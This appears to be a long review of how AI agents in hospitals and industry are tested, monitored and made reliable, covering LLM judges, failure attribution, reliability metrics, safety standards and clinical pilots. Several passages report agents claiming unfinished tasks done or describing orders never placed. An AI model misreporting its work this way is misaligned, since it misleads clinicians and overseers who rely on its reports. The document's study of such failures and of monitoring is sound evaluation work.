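The main measure was discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flagged. A judge that flags 60% of faulty runs and 56% of correct ones has a discrimination of only 0.04. Counting only the errors it caught would make it look far better than it is. The ranges in this table come from giving the judges different instructions.

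| What the judges received | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 54–56% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 39–44% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 6–8% |

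A better judge model would not improve on the −0.01 in the first row. Let V be the part of a run that the judge receives. If the faulty run and the correct run have the same V, the judge reads the same text both times and has the same probability q of raising a flag, so its expected discrimination is q − q = 0. This holds for both language models and pharmacists, unless the reviewer can get information from elsewhere, such as the patient's chart.

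When the judges saw only the final answer, they did no better if the fault had changed it. A reported potassium level of 4.1 looks as plausible as 3.1 to someone who can't check the record. For misreported values like this, also showing the judges the record's responses raised their discrimination by 0.64.

Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve the judges' discrimination overall, and lowered it by 0.18 for misreported values. Perhaps the judges found a wrong number more convincing when the reasoning repeated it, though Ghafouri did not test this. Misreported values were the hardest fault for the judges even when they could see everything. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe", and nine of the judges' explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Like the agents that received raw evidence from MedGuard, the judges did not always act on an error they had noticed.

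The judges, the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker missed different things:

| Planted fault | Number | Caught by the benchmark's grader | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's record number | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
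| Order or missing order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because it evaluates only the order and the answer, which were both still correct. Even if an agent is right to order potassium for one patient without checking the level, doing the same for the next patient could be a serious mistake. Agents also skipped checks in unmodified runs. The checker flagged 9 of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader had passed, and in each of them the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that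 would justify this.

Together, the checker and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the faults. The dozen or so that both missed must all have been misreported values, since one or the other caught every fault of the other types. Unlike the grader, this combination doesn't need the right answers in advance, so a hospital could use something like it on real work. But correct runs had to pass the checker to enter the study, so the study can't show how often the checker raises false alarms. The judges do raise them, and if 1% of runs contained a fault, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false.

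Combining all six judges helped little, raising discrimination to about 0.85 from 0.81 for the best single judge, because they tended to miss the same faults. Medical training did not help either. MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, and was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses (four of nine).

The study used one simulated record system, short tasks and one fault at a time. No clinician reviewed its ratings of potential harm, and it did not test the strongest commercial models as judges. Those models would probably catch more of the visible faults, but they could not change the −0.01 result.

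These results support what Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues say about missing records, since hiding the requests and replies made the judges nearly useless. They give less support to the claim that opaque reasoning endangers the whole system, because the judges did about as well without the agent's reasoning as with it, and nobody looked inside the agent's model. However, stated reasoning is only a proxy for what happens inside a model, and a method that revealed the real process might have helped more.

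### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a hospital knows that a run failed, it has to find out where the run went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task for language-model agents, with annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

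Automated methods are much better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step did. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the steps that depend on one another. On runs from hand-crafted systems, it identified the right agent 73.0% of the time and the right step 29.1% of the time, or 53.4% if an error of up to five steps either way is allowed. On runs from algorithm-generated systems, it identified the right step 46.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone identified the right step in 18.9% of the hand-crafted runs and 38.8% of the algorithm-generated ones. *FALAT* found that larger models did not reliably solve the problem, though newer models may well do better.

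Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, partly because there are fewer candidates. In a team of four agents that takes 40 steps, a random guess has a one in four chance of picking the right agent and a one in 40 chance of picking the right step. When there is only one agent, as with the potassium agent, the hospital learns nothing from naming it.

Better records help here too. The benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes what each agent received as well as what it produced. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), using these full records improved attribution by up to 76.5%. Even when the full record is available, showing the investigating model only part of it can help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filtered out steps that were unlikely to matter but kept the context of each call, which raised the best method's accuracy on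 steps by 8.1 points, to 50.0%.

Some of the remaining errors may be defensible answers. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the decisive step is often ambiguous, and in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts labeled 289 failures using a method that allows several defensible answers. For the overheating battery, one engineer might blame the misread temperature map, while another might blame the planner for not comparing the location with the raw temperatures. Who is right depends partly on what the company can fix.

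Naming the module that failed is harder still when one model serves as several modules. In *OSReward* (2026), annotators sorted the failures of agents that operate computers into errors of perception, memory, planning and action, and could give a run more than one label. An error counted as planning if the agent had perceived the screen correctly but planned badly, so the annotators had to judge what the agent had perceived, often from its later behaviour. *AgentRx* (2026) avoids some of this guesswork with a checklist based on visible evidence. The checklist includes, for instance, whether a failed tool call had a badly formed request or met a connection error, which an investigator can determine from the log.

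In medicine, Tang and Wang tested whether process scores can identify a fault in an agent's run. MedHarnessBench scores each run on seven aspects of the process, such as whether the agent completed the required actions, used the right patient's evidence and verified its orders. They put one fault at a time into the records of clean runs without changing the final answer, then took the aspect whose score fell most as the diagnosis. The diagnosis was right 75.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

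It was weakest on two kinds of fault. It identified only 46.2% of faults involving evidence that was missing or belonged to another patient, and 51.4% of breaches of rules about authority and conduct. Mixing up patients is among the errors a hospital would most want to trace. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because each fault was designed to affect one of the seven scores, while a real failure can lower several at once. Some of the scores also come from a language model.

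The most convincing way to establish a cause is to change it and run the case again. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes two methods that replay runs with a correction or a planted fault. For the battery, an engineer would restore the saved state at the step where the agent read the map, replace "group 7" with "group 1", and let the agent continue. Since agents vary from run to run, the engineer should do this perhaps ten times with the correction and ten times without. If the agent requests a coolant inspection in nine of the corrected runs and one of the uncorrected runs, the misread location very probably caused the failure. Replay works even when nobody understands the model, but it needs a saved copy of everything the agent had received up to that point. A case involving a patient can be replayed only in a copy of the record.

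Even a successful replay shows that the wrong location led to the wrong command, but not why the model misread the map, so the engineer can't say which other maps it will misread. The model's opacity does the most harm here, because the company can correct this one case, add a check on locations and test many more maps, but it can't find and remove the defect directly.

### The case for opaque systems that pass their tests

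The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine can accept systems that can't be inspected, because doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as possible because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A doctor's judgement about an unusual patient can also be as opaque to colleagues as a neural network. London therefore thinks that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that preferring a simpler but less accurate model could lead to deaths.

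Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating a model both where it was built and elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians may trust a model too much when it comes with explanations, and seem less able to notice and correct its major errors. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues cite research in which even specialists trusted explanations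 that matched what they already knew, whether or not the explanations reflected the model.

Cinà and colleagues reply that developers should test every model thoroughly, and that whether a model also needs explaining depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction might not need it, while a tool that predicts complications might. They accept that explanations of images are hard to check, but argue that a doctor can check some explanations based on a patient's record. If an explanation names glucose and BMI as the main reasons for a prediction, the doctor knows what those words mean and can compare them with the patient. They also question the comparison with drugs, pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to recognise how the machine can fail. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate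 explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness, which matters even more for agents. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, includes the objection that an AI model's performance can drop severely in another hospital in the same city because the patients or the data differ. An agent can also change when its supplier updates the model or someone rewrites its instructions, and its test results then apply to a system the hospital no longer has. London's argument still holds in principle, but the hospital has to keep testing, while a drug company can rely on one set of trials for years.

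Neither London's argument nor that of Ghassemi and colleagues justifies missing records. Researchers can test a drug without knowing how it works, but they have to know which participants took which dose and what happened to them. Testing an agent likewise requires a record of its requests and replies. Someone who accepts an opaque model because it passed its tests has more reason to insist on a complete log, since the tests depend on it.

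London's view is hardest to defend when a model passes a test that does not show whether acting on its predictions is safe. Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction matched the data because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A further test on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. An agent that used the prediction to decide who could wait would withhold the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. The researchers could recognise the problem because they could see how the model treated asthma. A trial in which the agent chose who went to intensive care would probably have revealed it too, but only after some patients with asthma had been denied that care.

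## Measuring the reliability of the whole system

A hospital that accepts an opaque agent because it passed its tests has to know what the tests measured and whether there were enough of them. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge their systems, and used this to divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure all four by running the agent and recording what it does, so nobody has to see inside the model.

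### Consistency

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it does the same task under the same conditions. To score its outcomes, testers run each of T tasks several times, note the share of runs p that succeeded on each task, and average over the tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task it solves half the time scores 0, and a task it always solves or always fails scores 1. An agent that gets every potassium order wrong is therefore perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

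Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task and scores 0.04. With only a few runs per task, chance raises the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs per task, not 0.

The chance that an agent succeeds every time is often the more useful figure. If it solves a task in 80% of runs, the chance that five independent runs all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, while the chance that at least one succeeds is above 0.999. Some benchmarks report the latter, which suits a programmer who can try five versions and keep the one that works, but not an agent giving medication to a patient who gets only one dose.

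Comparing the two kinds of score also shows how failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of PhysicianBench tasks in an average run and 28% in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 10% in all three, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the paths an agent takes on different runs. Suppose the potassium agent reads the latest result, searches for existing orders and places an order, and on the next run does the search first. The two runs score 1 for how often each action is used, because the actions are the same. They score only 0.33 for sequence, because matching the two sequences takes two edits out of three steps. The change of order is harmless here, but an agent that searched for existing orders after placing its own could give a double dose. A last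 measure covers how much the agent's use of time and money varies between runs.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes are faults (such as timeouts), altered data formats, and reworded instructions with the same meaning. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the request scores 0.9. An agent that drops from 20% to 19% scores 0.95, so this measure should also be reported with accuracy.

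Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. To measure calibration, testers sort tasks into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence, c, with its actual success rate, y:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n/N) |y − c|

where n is the number of tasks in the group and N the total. An agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of its errors. Suppose two agents each place 100 orders and get 80 right. Agent A states 80% confidence every time. Agent B states 95% for the orders that are right and 30% for those that are wrong.

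| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Confidence separates right orders from wrong ones | Not at all | Perfectly |
| 1 minus the average squared error of the confidence (Brier score) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Agent B is less well calibrated but much more useful, because a pharmacist who checked only the 20 orders it was least confident about would find every mistake. Rabanser and colleagues use the figure in the last row as their overall measure of predictability, since it reflects both calibration and how well an agent's confidence separates correct orders from mistakes.

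Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for a severe one, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule severely in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits minor violations in four. A hospital is unlikely to consider these equal if the severe violation was a fatal dose. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averaging can hide rare disasters, and leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the mean of the other three scores.

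### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two general benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. Each model also attempted reworded, reformatted and deliberately disrupted versions of the tasks.

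Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. The agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

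Most models coped well with timeouts and altered formats, but several lost accuracy when only the wording of the request changed, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, but all the models were overconfident on the airline tasks, and for most of them, stated confidence did not distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. The newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for using agents to calculate doses.

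The study supports a claim about general-purpose agents, and neither benchmark is medical. The researchers used one set of controlling software for each benchmark and had GPT-4o judge the safety violations. Twenty-six tasks is also a small number. Errors in a benchmark can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy. When the researchers dropped the faulty airline tasks, predictability rose for almost every model, because confident, correct answers had been marked wrong against a faulty answer key. The potassium graders in MedAgentBench also had faults, so reliability scores from the original version would need the same caution.

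Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability measurements would be unnecessary only for a model that never fails. They are responding to the objection that more capable models will become reliable anyway. The objection has some force at high accuracy, because an agent with an average success rate of a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy that minimum is 0.04, so consistency could still be almost anything, but at 95% the minimum is 0.81. Even a high average doesn't show how reliably the agent handles reworded requests or how severe its failures are in the remaining 5% of cases.

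### How many tests a rare failure needs

Running a task five times can expose an agent that fails one time in five, but not one that fails once in 10,000. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

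Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for doctors, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the software library *reliability* calculates the exact requirement as 2,995 tests. For one in 10,000, an agent needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

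A perfect score on the 300 tasks of MedAgentBench would show only that an agent's failure rate was probably below one in 100 for patients and requests like those in the benchmark. Running each task 100 times would produce 30,000 runs, but they wouldn't be independent. An agent that always fails when a laboratory reports potassium in an unusual format could succeed in all 30,000 runs if none of the tasks has that format.

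Earlier evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining test results with prior knowledge, using Bayesian statistics. They also warn that using the upper limit as the best estimate, out of caution, can backfire. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, but the best estimate is much lower. Without prior knowledge, one standard method puts it at 0.33% and another at 0.17%. These estimates differ only because the methods represent ignorance differently, which is why Winkler and colleagues prefer real prior information. For a new agent, though, there may be little of it, and results from the previous model are only a rough guide.

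If ordinary code applies the potassium rule, a programmer can read the code and confirm the dose at every possible potassium level, without running 30,000 tests. A language model can't be checked by reading it, so all confidence that it applies the rule correctly has to come from tests.

A check outside the model can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 300 clean runs show that the agent orders a wrong dose less than 1% of the time, and a separate program catches all of 300 wrong doses that testers give it. If both results carry over to the ward, fewer than one order in 10,000 is wrong and gets past the check. This takes 600 tests instead of 30,000, though the confidence in the two results together is nearer 90% than 95%. The weak point is the assumption that the 300 wrong doses resemble the ones the agent will produce.

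### The targets that engineers use

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as a device that shuts off a burner when pressure gets too high. It grades these safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Rabanser and colleagues summarize the requirement for the highest level, SIL 4, as a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵. This is a simplification, because the bands listed by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, place 10⁻⁵ at the lower edge of SIL 4 for a function that operates at most once a year. The last column here applies the rule of three to the upper edge of each band.

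| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Clean tests to show it is below the upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A function that operates more often than once a year, as the potassium agent would, has a limit per hour instead. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the function must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Suppose an agent checks ten patients an hour and makes a dangerous error in one check out of 10,000. It would make one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, which is 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

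The hourly limit applies to the entire safety function. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add up the rates of all the parts in the chain, much as errors add up in a series system. If a sensor, a controller and a valve each have 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours, each alone would meet the SIL 2 limit of one per million hours. Together they have 1.2 per million hours and meet only SIL 1.

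These targets don't transfer directly to agents. The standard covers functions that bring a machine to a safe state, and most of an agent's failures aren't dangerous. Engineers also show that a device meets SIL 2 by calculating its failure rate from the known failure rates of its components and following strict design rules. By the rule of three, showing it through testing alone would mean running the device for three million hours, or over 300 years. A language model has no components with known failure rates, so it makes more sense to apply such a target to the simple checks around the agent, which engineers can analyse in the usual way.

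### Agents that monitor industrial equipment

Tests of complete monitoring agents are still far from measuring rates like these. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has 141 tasks about a data centre's cooling equipment, with 2.3 million sensor readings, records of how the machines fail, and 11 years of work orders. One agent coordinates four specialist agents, which fetch sensor data, match failures to sensors, analyse readings over time and handle work orders.

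In one task, an operator asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use for a given week. The chiller was switched off in the days before that week, so its power readings were all zero. The agent should respond that the data can't support a forecast, and it fails if it gives a plausible number.

Patel and colleagues compared seven models in two designs. When the coordinator could consult the specialists one at a time and react to each answer, the best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. When the coordinator had to write the whole plan first, no model completed more than 46%, and GPT-4.1 fell to 38%. An early mistake in a plan made in advance may affect every later step.

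The researchers also looked for types of failure in 881 trajectories. Among those not on an existing list, the most frequent were poor recovery from errors (160 cases), claiming to have completed an unfinished task (122) and unclear or superfluous output (110). The second resembles a failure in PhysicianBench, where some agents described an order in the note but never placed it. In about 10% of failures, the agent should have asked for clarification. When the researchers let the specialists ask the coordinator questions, the completion rate of Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66%. The same model graded the runs, so part of the gain may reflect bias toward its own output. In a check on 40 tasks, its grades had agreed with those of human experts more closely than GPT-4.1's did.

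Results varied widely between machines. The completion rate was 26.7% on extra tasks about faults in a metro train's compressor but nearly perfect on a set drawn from a system already in use, so an average over both would not represent either. Patel and colleagues argue that industry should judge agents by whether they succeed in every one of several attempts, but they report scores for single attempts.

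*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes an expanded version of AssetOpsBench with 467 tasks and finds that failures cluster where the agent has to count items across documents, combine sources or work out how pieces of equipment are connected. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to power transformers. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) uses a simulated appliance to measure whether agents find a fault and how efficiently they find it.

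*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed successor and covers eight kinds of equipment, including aircraft engines, bearings and batteries. Its 99 tasks, written with industry specialists, include estimating how long a part will last and deciding whether repairing it now is worth the cost. The agent has 39 tools that run published engineering methods. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%.

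| Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taking away the engineering tools | 80.8% | 25% |
| Moving from bearings to motors without new examples | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Replacing the tools with a search through equivalent text (battery tasks, informal wording) | 80.6% | 48.6% |

Most failures were coordination errors, in which the agent made valid tool calls in the wrong order or stopped too early. Badly formed calls were rare in the strongest models, so a format check would catch few of their errors. The drop between bearings and motors is the most worrying result for a company with a mixed fleet, because the tasks were similar and only the machine was different.

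The same specialists wrote the tools and the tasks, and they revised or rejected any task that the tools couldn't solve. The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent recognises that none of its tools is adequate. The chiller forecast in AssetOpsBench does test this to some extent. Li and colleagues say that industry studies usually require 85% accuracy before an agent works unsupervised. A burner cut-off that worked 85% of the time would not qualify even for SIL 1, which requires more than 90%. An accuracy of 85% may be enough for an agent that only estimates when to service a pump, but not for one that decides whether an overheating battery may stay in use.

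Running the full set of PHMForge tasks costs $20 to $50, so even 30,000 runs of single tasks would cost no more than about $15,000. Finding 30,000 different realistic cases with reliable answers would be much harder.

### Hazard analysis

Testers can only count the failures that their test cases happen to provoke. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and asks how the system could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system, lists how each could fail, and works out what would follow and who would notice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt it to agents by adding failures of memory, tool use, authority and cooperation between agents. For the potassium agent, part of the result might look like this:

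| Failure | Effect | Who would notice | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses yesterday's level | The patient gets potassium without needing it | Only someone who opens the chart | A program fetches the newest result before each order |
| The order has no unit | The dose is late | The pharmacist, at once | A format check |
| The agent reports an order it never placed | A low level goes untreated | Perhaps the doctor, after the next blood test | A program reads the record back |
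| A faulty search finds no existing orders | The patient gets a double dose | Perhaps the nurse | Regular test searches on a dummy patient who has an order |

Many teams rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three numbers to set priorities. An overdose rated 9, 2 and 5 scores 90, and so does a formatting nuisance rated 2, 9 and 5. Teams that use this score should therefore also consider severity separately.

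FMEA examines one failure at a time, but some accidents happen even when every part does its job. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair is wrong, yet no single component appears to have failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for such cases. Analysts diagram who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. They then ask how it could be dangerous to omit each command, give it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or continue it for too long.

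The agent might fail to give the command "order potassium" for a patient with a level of 2.9, or give it for a patient whose kidneys clear potassium poorly. It might give the command before the laboratory has repeated a damaged sample, or keep giving it every day after the level has recovered. The diagram would also show that feedback after a dose is missing in MedAgentBench, which no score on that benchmark could reveal.

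Both methods work to some extent without access to the inside of the model. An engineer can read an ordinary controller's rules to find out why it might give a dangerous command. With a language model, the team can list likely causes, such as an old reading or a misleading note, but can't tell when the list is complete. The team therefore has to assume that the agent might give any command its permissions allow, and set those permissions accordingly.

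### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which developers have designed and tested a system to work. Carmakers use the idea for self-driving functions, which they might limit to motorways in dry weather. A hospital could restrict the potassium agent to adults with normal kidney function, a result less than six hours old, a level between 3.0 and 3.4, and tablets rather than an infusion. A pharmacist would handle all other cases. These figures are illustrative, and clinicians would have to choose the real ones.

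A test score is meaningful only for a stated domain. If all the test patients were adults, a failure rate of one in 10,000 can't be assumed to hold for children. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical definition of reliability, the chance of working without failure for a given time under given conditions, is hard to apply to agents because nobody has specified the conditions, the mix of tasks or even what counts as a failure. That is true of a general assistant that browses the web, but a hospital can specify all three for an agent whose only task is potassium replacement.

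Even then, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognises that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That seems right, but an agent that handed over every case would then count as perfectly reliable and be useless, much like the program that passed many MedAgentBench tasks by doing nothing. The hospital should report how often the agent hands over a case alongside how often it fails.

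Narrow limits make testing practical, but they also exclude the varied requests for which a language model is most useful.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It brings the test results and the hazard analysis together and states what has to be true for them to count. For the potassium agent, the main claim might be that fewer than one check in 10,000 leads to a harmful order. The argument could run roughly as follows:

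| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely orders a wrong dose | Clean runs on varied cases within the domain | Test patients resemble those on the ward |
| A separate program stops most wrong doses | Planted errors, and a review of its code | Real errors resemble the planted ones |
| Staff deal promptly with the cases it stops | Timed drills, including nights | The ward has enough staff |

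The last column is the main thing this adds to a test score. Boeing made an assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond. If it had written that assumption down as a claim needing evidence, it would have had a reason to test it with a faulty sensor.

A safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A team that sets out to show that an agent is safe may make the same mistake, so someone outside the team should try to refute its argument.

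Pan and colleagues advise retesting every part affected by a new model, instruction, tool or stored document, because test results can stop being valid when an agent changes. Strictly speaking, an agent's 29,000 clean runs no longer count as evidence once its supplier replaces the model. A hospital can continue to collect evidence while the agent is in use if it records how many checks the agent makes. Without that number, the hospital can't tell whether three wrong orders in a month is a very good result or a very bad one, since the agent could have made 300 checks or 300,000.

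There is little sign that such arguments are common practice yet. In a July 2026 survey of four engineering fields, Al-Refai and colleagues found the same gaps in each under different names. Standard tests and formal verification were scarce, agents lacked safety guarantees that hold when conditions change or someone attacks the system, and people had inadequate means of overseeing them. The researchers conclude that the four fields face a single problem, and propose a shared scheme of graded certification like those in aviation and car safety.

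Shared methods would probably save much duplicated work, but each field would still have to set its own limits. A vehicle that loses power on a fast road justifies more tests than a dropped phone call. Rabanser and colleagues would also set stricter requirements for more independent agents. On that principle, an agent that drafts potassium orders for a pharmacist to approve would need less evidence of reliability than one that places the orders itself, as long as the pharmacist really checks them.

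## Clinical and industrial use, human oversight and rules

Few of the AI agents that researchers have built for medicine have been used with real patients. In *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of language-model agents that plan, use tools and correct themselves. They kept 43 of the 1,070 records they found. Most of these studies took place in a simulation or a laboratory, and they usually reported efficiency or diagnostic accuracy, but rarely whether patients got better or came to harm. The search ended in December 2025. In November 2026, Ardic still found relatively little prospective evidence from routine practice.

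One of the 43 studies describes MEDIC, which drafts the directions on prescription labels and uses fixed rules to stop a suggestion whose parts conflict. Its developers at Amazon reported in 2024 that it reduced near misses at the company's online pharmacy by 33%. A near miss is a mistake that someone catches before it reaches the patient, so this figure leaves out mistakes that nobody caught.

Hospitals are adopting agents faster than researchers are testing them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy at health organisations. Of the organisations, 28% had agents in use and another 44% were testing them, while 72% of the officials said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells security software and so benefits from worry about unapproved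 agents. But the problem is real, as an incident at an Ontario hospital showed in 2024. A meeting assistant joined a physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked there.

Some health systems openly use agents. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the patient lists of primary care providers.

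### Discharge summaries at Stanford

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. This takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026), whose researchers built an agent called MedAgentBrief to draft the main part. As *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* explains, a language model writes a first version from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the other notes in order, adds what matters and tags each new statement with its source. A final pass checks for claims that the notes don't support.

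TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 in which researchers tested an AI agent that drafts discharge summaries with 11 hospital doctors. The researchers published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The agent emailed new drafts every night, 1,274 in all, and the doctors could use, edit or ignore them. They used the agent's text for 57% of the 384 discharges.

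The doctors also rated 100 unedited drafts for safety. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm, though two investigators who examined that draft decided it posed no risk. A quarter of the drafts left something out, 20% contained an inaccuracy and 2% contained an invented statement. Some left out doubts about a diagnosis that the next doctor may need to know about.

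These ratings are good evidence against frequent severe errors. If one draft in 20 had been severely harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about 0.6%. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The sample also probably favours the agent, because doctors are more likely to leave a bad draft unused, and they rated only 7% of unused drafts, compared with 40% of used ones.

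The pilot had no control group of doctors who worked the same weeks without the drafts. The average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the researchers compared August to October with the preceding spring and summer, so a quieter season could explain part of the fall. The attention doctors received as study participants could also explain part of it. Only ten doctors answered the survey, and two of them had higher burnout scores afterwards.

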